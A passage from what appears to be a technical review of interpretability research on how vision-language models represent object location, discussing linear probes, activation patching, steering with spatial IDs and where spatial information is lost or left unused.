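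Scores fell with distance on every task. Theodoridis and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the vision encoder, but averaging over image tokens could account for part of it. At 30 metres, a barrel measures 34 by 43 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 image. If Qwen3-VL takes the image at full size, it produces about 2,000 image tokens, and the barrel covers the area of only one or two. The barrel's tokens then make up about 1/1,400 of the average, compared with about 1/40 at 5 metres, where the barrel is six times as wide and high.

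The study's results suggest that the averages left out some information. For a pedestrian at 50 metres in Ovis2.5, the rescaled accuracy rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The language model gets information about the pedestrian only from the encoder, so the information behind this rise must already have been in the encoder's output, although the probe on the average did not detect it.

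### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

InternVL3.5 answered the blinker question correctly half the time, while a probe on its last token's vector, from which the model chooses its next word, was almost always right. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, and other studies of VLMs have found similar gaps.

At that point the model's choice is itself a linear rule. Each vocabulary entry has a vector *u*, and the model prefers "Left" to "Right" when

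(*u*(Left) − *u*(Right)) · *h* > 0

A probe can use any direction and any threshold, but the model has to use this direction and a threshold of zero. The blinker might shift the model's scores the right way every time, but never far enough to change which answer scores highest. A model that gave the same answer to every image would score exactly 50%.

Similar words may also compete with the intended answer. Theodoridis and colleagues trained another probe on the scores for all roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries, but forced it to use only a few. In many cases it closed most of the gap by using entries closely related to the answers, such as "tw" for "two". In others it found no useful entries, or relied on ones with no apparent connection to the question.

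Whether a model shows a cognitive failure also depends on how the prompt is worded. Qwen3-VL answered every blinker question correctly when the prompt listed the possible answers. When the researchers left out the list and compared the probabilities of the two answers, its accuracy dropped to 52%.

To check that the probes had found something the models use, the researchers added the probes' directions to activations while the models described an image. Steering towards "no pedestrian" removed the pedestrian from the description in 94–100% of usable cases, depending on the model, though the researchers counted a case as a success if any of five steering strengths worked. In DriveFusionQA, the same method changed the number of pedestrians in only 3 of 38 cases, though a probe could read the number well. Steering orientation did not work.

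Probes trained on simulated scenes also worked on real street photographs, with accuracies of 82–98% for whether pedestrians were present and 62–90% for how many there were. The researchers had no matching photographs for the blinker or the side of the road, so the results on spatial relationships come only from simulated scenes.

### Reading location from a blank image

Many studies reduce dilution by averaging only the patches that cover the object. But the researcher has to know where the object is to choose those patches, and the choice can reveal that location.

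*Sparse Groundings*, a 2026 benchmark for checking claims about visual representations, measures this effect. In one test, a probe used activations from SigLIP 2, a family of vision encoders that includes Qwen3-VL's, to predict which cell of a 7 by 7 grid contained an object. With activations from the object's patches, the probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for the 49 cells) of 0.991, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. A probe given activations from the same patch locations in a uniform blank image reached 0.998. Blank-image accuracy was at least 0.978 for all eight representations tested, which came from six vision encoders and two sparse autoencoders.

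The position vectors explain how this can happen. If the cup is in the top-left cell, the average over its patches combines cup content with that cell's position codes. Removing the cup changes the content but leaves the position codes, which are enough for the probe to predict the location. The encoder does label each patch with its place, but the probe's score of 0.991 is not evidence that the encoder represents where the cup is, because the researcher used the cup's location to choose which patches to average.

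Reading the same patches in every image avoids this problem. Averaging over the whole image also avoids it, because every image then contributes the same set of position codes. The whole-image average may be too strict a test for location, while the object's patches are too lenient, so a result from only one of them is hard to interpret.

The benchmark also applies probes to an equal number of background patches from images that contain the object elsewhere. In every encoder, probes could recover the object's identity and attributes from those patches too, so a probe that finds "cup" in the cup's patches doesn't show that the information is only there. On natural photographs, probes on the object's own patches did better than the strongest control in five of the six encoders. The exception was MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of an image.

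Vision models can encode position even without position vectors. Convolutional networks, an older type of vision model, apply the same small filters everywhere in the image and receive no code for location. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) traced much of their position information to the border of zeros that engineers add around the image. When the researchers removed this border from VGG16, a probe recovered much less about position. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that a black canvas gave such networks richer position information than a white or average-coloured one, so even the shade of a blank control image can affect the comparison.

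### Location from random weights

Probes can also perform well on a network that has not been trained. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) moved a camera through 289 places on a 17 by 17 grid in a virtual laboratory, with 24 viewing directions at each. They passed the views through networks built for object recognition and trained linear regressions to predict the camera's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall. None of the networks was a VLM, and the regressions predicted the viewer's location in the room rather than an object's location in the picture.

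The regressions worked well on places left out of training, even when they were trained on only 30% of the places. They also worked on networks with random weights, including an untrained vision transformer, the type of encoder that most VLMs use. A likely reason is that views from neighbouring places look alike, and a network with random weights tends to give similar activations to similar images. The regression can then interpolate between the places it was trained on.

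The baselines in this experiment ignored the images. One guessed at random, and the other always gave the same answer, such as the centre of the room. If a probe beats them, the activations carry information about location, but the pixels carry that information too. To measure what training contributes in a VLM, one should run the same probe on a copy with random weights and take the difference between the two results.

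Luo and colleagues also looked for units that behaved like place cells, the brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They found many, but removing the most place-like units hardly affected the predictions. Removing the units with the largest regression weights hurt the predictions more, though the remaining units still carried some of the information. A unit that responds in a neat spatial pattern may therefore matter no more for decoding than units that look like noise.

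### Predicting coordinates

Latitude and longitude offer a harder test, since a photograph's pixels don't directly reveal where on Earth someone took it. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, trained ridge regressions to predict both from a single summary token per image. They scored the predictions *ŷ* by

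*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *ȳ* is the average coordinate. A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

Models trained with text did much better. Encoders trained only on images mostly averaged below 0.3, while the larger models also trained on text averaged above 0.4 and reached about 0.8 on landmarks. A comparison on shared training data supports the idea that the text is responsible. On landmarks, a 300-million-parameter MetaCLIP encoder trained on images and captions scored 0.70, while a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained on the same collection without the captions scored 0.56.

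Even so, these scores don't show that the models contain a map of the world. A regression could get a good *R*² from a list of clues, by adding up weighted directions for "Eiffel Tower", "Japanese shop sign" and thousands of others, each with its own coordinates. Leaving a country such as Spain out of the training photographs and then testing on it would help to distinguish a map from a list. The predictions are also coarse. Gemma 3 had the smallest overall error of the five text-trained models compared, yet half its landmark predictions were off by more than 960 kilometres, and half of those in Oceania were off by more than 7,200 kilometres.

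The prompt made a large difference here too. Without any text, *R*² in Gemma 3 fell through the later layers and sometimes became negative. When the prompt asked for the latitude and longitude, the decline was much smaller, and Qwen2.5-VL reached an *R*² of 0.88 on landmarks. A low score at the last token may only mean that the prompt didn't require the model to move the information there.

A regression probe that predicts well does not identify the dimensions that control the model's answer. Locatelli and colleagues replaced the values of the dimensions the probe weighted most heavily, early in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with values from a photograph of another place. They wanted the model to name the original landmark but put it in the new location. At best, this worked in 11% of 208 cases, although their strict text matching probably missed some near-successes.

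### Linear, nonlinear and regression probes

A small neural network can detect nonlinear patterns that a linear probe misses. Locatelli and colleagues tried one with a single hidden layer and found no significant improvement for any model. The image-only encoders' weak results are therefore unlikely to come from a simple nonlinear code that the ridge regression missed.

In other cases a nonlinear probe will do better, but it may be computing the property itself. Suppose an activation encodes which side the cup is on as +1 or −1 along one direction, and which side the book is on as +1 or −1 along another. A linear probe can read either side, but it can't detect whether the two objects are on the same side. It would have to give positive scores to (1,1) and (−1,−1), and negative scores to (1,−1) and (−1,1). But the weights cancel within each pair, so both pairs of scores add up to 2*b*, where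 *b* is the probe's bias, and 2*b* can't be both positive and negative. A network with one hidden layer can solve this. Its success would show that the activation contains both sides, which the linear probes had already shown, but not that the model has computed whether they match.

Probe results also depend on the choice between classification and regression. If a model stores a bicycle's heading θ as cos θ along one direction and sin θ along another, the headings form a circle. A linear classifier can then distinguish eight headings perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one of eight points on a circle from the rest. But a linear regression that predicts θ in degrees from −180 to 180 can reach an *R*² of only about 0.61 when headings are evenly spread, because headings of −179° and 179° have almost the same activation but their targets are 358 apart. The regression is exact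 if it predicts cos θ and sin θ instead. Longitude has the same problem in the Pacific, where it jumps from 180° to −180°.

A linear classifier can decode location in an image under looser conditions than a linear regression can. A classifier over a 7 by 7 grid has a separate set of weights for each of the 49 cells, so it can work even when neighbouring cells have dissimilar codes. A regression is more constrained because it has only two sets of weights, one for each coordinate, to cover the whole grid. It can still fit arbitrary codes if the training data include every position.

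### What a high or low score supports

Suppose a probe reads the cup's side with 95% accuracy on new images, and the same readout fails on blank images and on a copy of the model with random weights. This would show that training has put information about the cup's side into those tokens, in a form that a weighted sum can extract, at least for images of this kind. If the probe's input vector was an average over the whole image, the model has very probably bound the cup to its side. If it consisted of separate averages for the left and right halves, an ordinary cup detector would be enough to explain the accuracy. In either case, the result would not show whether the code is map-like or whether the model's answer depends on it.

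A low score supports much less, because it may come from dilution, a curved code, a prompt that never mentioned the cup, or too few images. Theodoridis and colleagues had 100 test images for each two-class task and distance, so chance alone moves the accuracy by about five points either way. The 58% in the table for the pedestrian's direction is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing.

The exception is the last token at the last layer. There, the model chooses between "Left" and "Right" by the sign of (*u*(Left) − *u*(Right)) · *h*, which is itself a linear probe. So if even the best linear probe there does no better than chance, the model can't reliably choose the correct word, whatever its earlier layers contain.

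## Swapping and steering activations to find where location is used

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. For example, an activation might have two numbers that both rise as the cup moves right, but no later layer uses the first. A probe could read the location perfectly from the first number, but only changing the second could affect the answer.

Researchers mainly intervene by replacing an activation with one from another image (activation patching) or by adding a chosen vector to it (steering). Patching inserts only activations that the model actually computes, but it carries over everything that differs between the two images. Steering can target one property, but it may produce an activation that no image would. Kang and colleagues used both methods to study how VLMs answer questions about left and right.

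### Swapping a photograph with its mirror image

The photographs came from COCO-Spatial, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with spatial relations. The researchers ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, asking the same question both times about which side an object was on. At one layer of the original run, they replaced some activations with those from the mirrored run, then let the model finish. They swapped the activations for all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or only the words for the objects, and repeated this at other layers.

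They measured the effect by

belief shift = (*P*(original) − *P*(swapped)) / (*P*(original) − *P*(mirrored))

where each *P* is the model's score for the answer that is correct for the original photograph. If the score is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirror image and 0.3 after the swap, the belief shift is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that the model answered as if it had received the mirror image.

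Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, which faded with depth, while the effect of swapping the text tokens grew. Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. In a model that receives the image only at the input, the text tokens start out identical in both runs, so swapping them at that point does nothing, while swapping the image tokens is equivalent to showing the mirror image. After the last layer, only the final text token matters, so the influence has to move from image tokens to text tokens somewhere in between. The experiment shows that it moves around the middle layers, and that swapping the object words alone changes the answer in a narrow band of those layers. Swapping an equal number of other words had much less effect. This is what one would expect if location information passes from the image tokens to the object words, and from there to the final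 token.

As a control, the researchers recoloured the photograph instead of mirroring it. The belief shifts then ranged from about −20 to 20, which they interpret as noise and as evidence that the mirror swap isolates spatial information. The numerator alone would have been a better control, because recolouring a photograph should hardly affect an answer about left and right, which leaves the denominator close to zero and makes the ratio unstable. For example, with scores of 0.90 for the original, 0.89 for the recoloured version and 0.95 after the swap, the belief shift is −5, although the swap changed the score by only 0.05.

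A more informative colour experiment used two images in which two objects kept their places but had their colours reversed, and asked which object had which colour. Swapping the middle-layer activations of the colour words between the images changed the answer far more than swapping those of other words did. Kang and colleagues infer that the activation for a word such as "red" encodes the location of the red object, which the model then matches to the location of the named object. If so, models use location to bind properties to objects even when the question isn't about location. But the swap can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the activation encodes the red object's identity directly.

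### Extracting spatial IDs

If object words carry locations, one should be able to separate the location from the rest of the word's activation. The researchers placed an object *o* in each cell (*i*, *j*) of a 4 by 4 grid and recorded the activation φ of its word each time. They subtracted the average over the 16 cells, then averaged the results over *N* objects:

Δ(*i*, *j*) = (1/*N*) Σₒ [φ(*o*; *i*, *j*) − φ̄(*o*)]

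The result, Δ(*i*, *j*), is the spatial ID of that cell. The table shows the calculation for an invented example with a 2 by 2 grid, two objects and activations of two numbers each.

| Position | "cup" | Minus its average, (5, 1) | "book" | Minus its average, (2, 6) | Spatial ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4.2, 2) | (−0.8, 1) | (0.8, 7) | (−1.2, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Top right | (5.8, 2) | (0.8, 1) | (3.2, 7) | (1.2, 1) | (1, 1) |
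| Bottom left | (3.8, 0) | (−1.2, −1) | (1.2, 5) | (−0.8, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Bottom right | (6.2, 0) | (1.2, −1) | (2.8, 5) | (0.8, −1) | (1, −1) |

Subtracting each word's average removes the part that doesn't depend on the object's location, such as the word's meaning. Averaging over objects removes the small differences between "cup" and "book". The average difference between the right and left columns then gives a horizontal direction, here (2, 0), and the average difference between the rows gives a vertical direction, (0, 2).

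To extract the IDs, Kang and colleagues pasted pairs of rendered objects onto natural backgrounds in 86,400 combinations. They tested 11 VLMs from the LLaVA, LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Six pairs of objects gave roughly the same IDs as 56 pairs. The activations of the object words also contained locations when the question was only whether the objects were in the image, so a model doesn't need a spatial question to copy locations there.

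### How attention could copy a location into a word

The researchers also offer a simplified account of where the IDs come from. Suppose that when the model processes the word "cup", one attention head puts nearly all its weight on the patch *p*\* that shows the cup. The head multiplies that patch's vector by two fixed matrices, *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒᵤₜ, and adds the result to the word's activation. If the patch vector is the simple sum of content and position code *P*ψ(*p*\*) described earlier, the cup's content is the same in every cell, so subtracting the average over cells removes it and leaves

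Δ(*p*\*) ≈ *M*(ψ(*p*\*) − ψ̄), with *M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵥ*P*

where ψ̄ is the average position code. *M* doesn't depend on the object, which would explain why different objects share the same IDs.

To check this, they predicted the IDs from the models' position codes with a linear map limited to two or three components of the codes. With two components, *R*² was 0.46 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.61 in both LLaMA 3.2 Vision 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With three (a rank-3 fit), it rose to 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90, respectively. They suggest that the three components represent horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre.

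Two components may not be enough for a simpler reason. The published procedure takes the strongest components of the position codes without first subtracting their average, so the strongest one could be mostly that average, which is the same everywhere and can't help predict an ID. The two-component fit would then have one useful axis and the three-component fit would have two, which would explain why the first captures roughly half the variance and the second captures most of it. The researchers also measured the fit on the same IDs they used to compute it, and there are only 16 cells. Almost any two codes that vary smoothly across an image will resemble each other, so the fit is compatible with copying but does not establish it.

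Other work supports parts of the account. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching to trace localisation to a small number of attention heads, in early to middle layers of LLaVA and middle to late layers of InternVL. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) edited the position code inside the vision encoders of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 while holding the content fixed. It proposes a chain from that code to the image tokens and then to the answer, but did not test the whole chain. Mirroring the code also made Qwen2.5-VL worse at counting, so the edit affects more than left and right.

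### Steering answers with spatial IDs

If a model uses spatial IDs to locate objects, replacing the ID for "left" in the activation for the word "cup" with the ID for "right" should make the model answer as though the cup were on the right. Kang and colleagues tested this by adding the ID of one cell to the object word's activation and subtracting the ID of the horizontally opposite cell. On COCO-Spatial, choosing the IDs to oppose the model's original answer reversed its preference between the two options in a median of about 64% of cases across the 11 models (the paper reports both 64.4% and 64.6%). Random vectors of the same length reversed the preference in 29.5% of cases.

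The paper also reports an average effect of 43.6% above chance, without giving a formula. This doesn't match the difference between the two medians (about 35 percentage points), that difference rescaled by the noise level ((64.4 − 29.5)/(100 − 29.5) = 49.5%), or the relative increase from 29.5 to 64.4 (118%). It may be the average of the 11 differences between IDs and noise, which need not equal the difference between the medians, but the published figures aren't enough to check this.

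Noise has such a large effect partly because the interventions are very large. The researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's activation. In the invented example, the word "cup" at the top left is (4.2, 2). Adding the scaled ID for the top right and subtracting the one for the top left gives about (37.1, 2), which is eight times as long as the original. The model's own activation for a cup at the top right is only (5.8, 2). The researchers say that subtracting the opposite ID keeps the length roughly constant, but that would be true only if the two IDs were nearly the same. A change this large may obscure the word's meaning, and if locations lie along a curve, it would move the activation off that curve.

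The 64% flip rate should also be compared with the roughly 50% expected if the intervention merely destroyed the location and left the model to guess between two answers. The researchers reported the three layers where IDs worked best and used those same layers for the noise, which favours the IDs. Results vary widely between models, as shown by a test that compares IDs taken from the object words with IDs taken in the same way from the words "left" and "right" in the question. The entries are the percentages of answers that steering changed.

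| Model | Object-word IDs added to object words | Object-word IDs added to "left" and "right" | IDs from "left" and "right" added to object words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 81% | 48% | 51% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 72% | 48% | 39% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 46% | 26% | 31% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 48% | 15% | 19% |

Intervening on the object words clearly works best in all four models. But the flip rates for the two LLaVA models stay below the 50% that guessing alone could produce, so they do not show that the vector moved the object rather than erasing its location.

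The direction of the change is more convincing evidence. In 100 photographs, the rightmost IDs raised the score for "right" and the leftmost ones raised the score for "left", whichever was correct. In LLaVA, moving an ID horizontally did not affect answers about above and below, and moving it vertically did not affect answers about left and right. Damage to the activation would not produce such a selective effect. Steering also worked for questions about whether two objects were near or far apart, and whether one object was between two others. Kang and colleagues say, however, that the IDs may be only one component of a more complex, nonlinear mechanism.

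### Depth, errors, training and video

A two-dimensional grid has no axis for depth, so a single position can't represent both height and depth correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to use the vertical axis for both. IDs that raised the score for "above" also raised the score for "in front", and IDs that lowered the score for "above" favoured "behind". The paper is inconsistent about this pairing, because a figure caption groups "above" with "in front" but the main text groups it with "behind". The main text's version would be more natural, since distant objects on the ground appear higher in a photograph. Under either pairing, the model confuses height with depth.

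The researchers also used IDs to investigate wrong answers. They projected the two object words onto the horizontal direction and compared the resulting order with the true one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA 3.2 Vision 11B, the two orders disagreed more often when the answer was wrong, so the language model was apparently reasoning from wrong locations. To find the source of these errors, they blurred either the object or other parts of the picture. Blurring other parts affected LLaVA's wrong answers more than its correct ones, which they attribute to poor object detection by the vision encoder. LLaMA showed no such difference, so they suspect that its errors arise in the transfer from image to words.

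Inserting the correct IDs into the object words raised accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4% in LLaVA at layer 1, but by only about 1% in LLaMA, at intermediate layers. LLaMA had less room to improve because it started with higher accuracy. The insertion is better evidence that wrong IDs cause wrong answers than the projection results, which a shared cause could also explain, but it doesn't establish what goes wrong in any particular photograph.

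Spatial IDs may also help with training. The researchers trained part of Qwen2-VL-2B's vision encoder on synthetic pictures, adding a penalty when the spatial ID at layer 11 pointed in the wrong direction. After 3,200 steps, accuracy on COCO-Spatial had risen from 77% to 91%, compared with 85% without the penalty. Both versions used the same kind of images, so the six-point gap suggests that supervising the spatial ID helped the model generalise to photographs.

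For video, the researchers placed an object in different frames of an eight-frame clip and extracted temporal IDs by the same subtraction. In LLaVA-Video, later IDs steered answers towards "after" and earlier ones towards "before". LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 receive timing information as text rather than as a position code for each frame, so attention copying a position code can't fully explain the IDs. The IDs are also unevenly spaced, with those for the last frame or two far from the rest. The researchers suggest this is because many training questions need only the end of the clip.

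### A replication with stricter controls

In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) repeated the main experiment with better controls and linked the image tokens to the words. They studied LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, mostly on simple pictures of two or three coloured shapes. Swapping two shapes in the picture reversed the correct answer without changing the question. Patching activations between the two versions was most effective at the image tokens in early layers, the object words in middle layers and the final token in late layers.

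Replacing all the image tokens with those from the exchanged picture shifted the location component in the object words and, averaged over layers, reversed 51–69% of the answers, depending on the model. This is direct evidence that the location component in the object words depends on the image tokens.

Steering the object words reversed up to 75% of answers in LLaVA, 94% in InternVL and 88% in Pixtral, all well above chance. Random vectors of the same length, vectors perpendicular to the location axis and IDs computed from shuffled labels all reversed far fewer answers. The shuffled IDs are a particularly good control because they come from the same activations and differ only in which location goes with which vector. However, the pictures showed shapes at fixed places and were much simpler than COCO photographs.

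The objects' locations aren't enough to answer the question, because swapping "cup" and "book" in it reverses the answer. The model must also represent which object the question asks about (the target) and which one it compares it with (the reference). Song and colleagues subtracted each word's activation as the reference from its activation as the target and averaged the differences over many words, which gave a consistent "role direction". Subtracting this direction from the target's activation and adding it to the reference's reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than doing the same with random perpendicular vectors.

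Strengthening the role direction made answers about photographs from the What'sUp test more consistent. In Pixtral, the share of question pairs answered correctly in both orders rose from 69.1% to 72.3%. So even if the locations form a map, the question adds something more like grammar, because the role direction supplies the asymmetry that Camp says distinguishes a sentence from a list of words.

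### When the model goes back to the image

The route through object words fits questions about how two named objects are related. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this route by making the image tokens and text tokens carry conflicting information. Answers about spatial relations followed the text tokens in 98% of synthetic examples and 91% of natural ones.

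Patching can give very different results for colour. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared objects in normal and unusual colours, such as a yellow and a blue banana. Patching only the text tokens changed 0–2% of answers in nine models, while patching only the image tokens reproduced most of the full effect. An experiment on one kind of question therefore can't establish which tokens a VLM relies on in general.

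Some questions require the model to find a location first and then look up what is there. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied this in Qwen2-VL-7B with prompts that described all but one of the objects in a picture, leaving the model to describe the remaining one. At the final token, activations grouped by that object's position around layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape from about layer 23. They found one set of attention heads that computes the position and another, slightly later, that uses it to retrieve the object's features from the image tokens.

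They tested the retrieval step by changing the image tokens' attention keys. For objects in a 2 by 2 arrangement, they averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many images, then used this average to swap the positions encoded in two objects' keys. When asked for the colour of one shape, the model then gave the colour of the other in 93–99% of cases. Because the difference is averaged over many objects, it contains little information about any particular one, so the heads must look objects up largely by position.

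Weak position codes also seem to cause binding errors. In a 4 by 4 arrangement, accuracy was 79% when the objects were distinct but 59% when many shared a colour or shape. Replacing the final token's activation at layer 18 with the average for the same position in the easier pictures raised accuracy on the harder ones to 70%. That recovers about half of the loss, so something else must account for the rest.

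Cui and colleagues found a similar sequence in the same model. When they replaced the final token's activation with one from another picture, layers 20–22 transferred the choice among three squares, and later layers transferred the colour itself. But their results limit how much spatial IDs can explain. Most of the information about order came from the vision encoder, including the copy in the background strips. Song and colleagues likewise found that patching the objects with their surrounding strips reversed 5–34% of answers, far fewer than patching the whole image.

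To test whether the language model could answer without the encoder's signal, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with tokens from an image showing only that square, centred, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy dropped a lot but stayed above chance (one in three). Swapping only the squares' tokens, which had not reliably changed the answer before, now did so in layers 11–20. The language model had evidently built its own record of the squares' order, which normally serves as a backup to the encoder's signal.

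They also added the directions of their position probes to all the image tokens on COCO photographs. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions, and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 9.6%. They chose the strength separately for each photograph for both probe and random directions, which inflates the absolute figures. The method doesn't use the objects' locations, so it can't add information about which object is on the left and must make information that is already there easier to use. Directions trained on horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of vertical errors, almost as many as the 35% corrected by directions trained on vertical arrangements, so the directions are less specific to one axis than their names suggest.

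Similar indices appear in models that process sound. In *Who Says What*, Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) made videos of four animals in the corners of the screen, each saying the name of a country. To answer which animal said "Japan", the four models they studied first retrieved when the word occurred, then the speaker's position, and finally the animal. Patching in activations from videos with swapped times or positions changed the answers accordingly. The models did this task badly without help, so the prompt listed the other three animal-country pairs. The models could therefore have answered by elimination, and they may use a different process without the list.

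Many of these papers call the indices "symbolic", but they use the word in different senses. Assouel and colleagues use it for a position code that is independent of an object's content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images shifted models from positional to symbolic binding, where "symbolic" means matching content directly instead of using position. In Greenberg's terms, a position code that varies smoothly with location would be iconic, not symbolic.

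### Spatial directions without images

Location codes can arise without vision. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave the text-only model Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of a spatial model because the sentence contains the word "above" and the probe may just detect that word.

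They therefore tested whether the relations were arranged like directions in space. If so, "below" should point the opposite way from "above", and "above and right" should match the sum of "above" and "right". At layer 24, "above" and "below" were 63 degrees from exactly opposite, but only 12 degrees after the researchers projected the activations onto a few main dimensions. For diagonal relations, the projection reduced the average angle between the sum and the actual direction from 67 degrees to 6. "Left" and "right" were within about 15 degrees of opposite even before the projection. Most of the spatial order therefore lies in a small part of the activation, and the projection removes the part where it does not hold.

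The experiments by Song and colleagues are a better test because they defined an object's location by the layout that the text described, not by the order in which it named the objects. When the models received the same written descriptions, steering with IDs reversed up to 46–65% of answers in the language models on which the three VLMs are built, and up to 54–87% in the VLMs themselves. Language models can thus form usable location codes without training on images, though steering has a stronger effect in the versions with such training.

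### Is a grid of spatial IDs a map?

The 16 IDs formed an approximate 4 by 4 grid when Kang and colleagues plotted them along their horizontal and vertical directions. Arbitrary codes, each perpendicular to all the others, would also produce a perfect grid, so the plot's resemblance to a map doesn't by itself show that the IDs encode one. The horizontal direction is an average of differences between columns, so it would weight the four columns in proportion to −3, −1, 1 and 3. Projecting the codes onto it would space the columns evenly, and the same holds for the rows.

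The share of variance that the two directions explain is better evidence. With 16 perpendicular codes, it would be 2/15, or about 13%. In Qwen and LLaVA, it was at least about 50%, even when the researchers varied object size. Neighbouring cells therefore have much more in common than arbitrary codes would. But up to about half of the variance lies outside the flat grid and might reflect curvature, noise or something other than location. In some of the 11 models, the horizontal and vertical directions were also strongly correlated. A skewed grid can still work as a map, but the more closely the directions align, the harder it is to tell a move right from a move up.

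The steering results are consistent with a map, but many are also consistent with a list. A model with an arbitrary code for each cell could also reverse its left/right answer when given another cell's code. The near/far questions are a stricter test, because stored left/right orderings contain no distances. However, Cui and colleagues found that the language model's own representation mostly encodes relative position, while the vision encoder encodes both relative and absolute position. The model's representation of the word "cup" may therefore be closer to "leftmost of three" than to a coordinate, at least in their scenes of three evenly spaced objects.

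None of these experiments tested interpolation, which would mean estimating a middle column's ID from the IDs of the outer columns and adding that estimate, at its natural length, to "cup".

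## Where spatial information is lost and where it goes unused

Suppose a VLM answers that a cup is to the right of a book when it is to the left. The vision encoder may never have encoded the arrangement, a later stage may have discarded it, or the information may still be present when the model produces its answer but not determine that answer. These faults need different fixes, even though they all produce the same wrong answer.

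To separate them, a researcher needs probes at two or more stages and at least one intervention. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Probe at an early stage | Probe just before the answer | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | Fails | Fails | Swapping in image tokens from a picture with the opposite layout leaves the answer unchanged |
| Discarded on the way | Succeeds | Fails | Supplying the layout at a later stage corrects the answer |
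| Present but unused | Succeeds | Succeeds | Strengthening the layout signal, or weakening whatever competes with it, corrects the answer |

Theodoridis and colleagues found both perceptual and cognitive failures in driving scenes. In the perceptual failures, the model may never have encoded the information, or may have lost it later. In the cognitive failures, the model encodes the information but doesn't use it.

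As with the distant pedestrian in Ovis2.5, if a probe at a later stage or the model itself succeeds, the earlier stages must have had the information, even if a probe there missed it.

### Answers that beat the probe

*Response Wide Shut?* tested whether models could identify if one object in a synthetic picture was to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. It also trained linear probes to predict the same four labels from the outputs of the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

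| Model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 50.5% | 49.0% | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NEXT, 7 billion | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| BLIP-2, 7 billion | 50.4% | 50.0% | 27.7% | 25.0% |
| InstructBLIP, 7 billion | 50.4% | 57.0% | 27.7% | 26.8% |

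The paper attributes the weak results to the vision encoder and suggests that LLaVA-1.5's language model, which was trained on more spatial examples, compensates for part of the loss. But a language model can't recover a layout it never receives. Typical arrangements don't explain LLaVA-1.5's answers either, since Vicuna, the language model it is built on, scored 25.6% without the picture. LLaVA-1.5's projector must therefore have passed on the layout, and the probe failed to detect it.

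One reason is that the probes use an average over all the tokens, which removes much of the layout. Another is that, as the paper describes them, the encoder and projector probes receive the picture but not the question. If a dog is to the left of a bench, the correct label is "left" when the question is about the dog and "right" when it is about the bench. Unless the questions name the objects in a predictable order, a probe given only the picture can at best distinguish horizontal from vertical arrangements, which gives 50% accuracy. The encoder probes scored between 47% and 50.5% in all eight models tested. Only the projector of InstructBLIP, which normally receives the question too, gave a result clearly above this range.

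The same averaged probes were over 90% accurate at counting objects in all but one of the encoders. Averaging harms counting much less than it harms locating objects, so this contrast doesn't show that the encoders represent number better than layout.

### Projectors that compress the image

BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a projector that replaces several hundred patch vectors with 32 new vectors, none tied to a fixed place in the image. In *Lost in Space* (2024), Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of such projectors to test whether this step discards the layout. The classifiers recovered little spatial information when the projector stayed fixed, but much more when the researchers trained it too. A few vectors can therefore hold the layout, but ordinary training had not led these projectors to keep it in a form the classifiers could read.

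Many later open models keep the grid of patches, at most merging neighbours, and their projectors seem to lose little of the coarse layout. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, trained linear probes on the last prompt token in seven models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families. At the first layer they recorded, the probes already classified whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another with over 92% accuracy in every model. That information must have come through the projector. But the scenes contained only two objects, so these projectors might still lose finer detail.

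### The relation word in CLIP's text encoder

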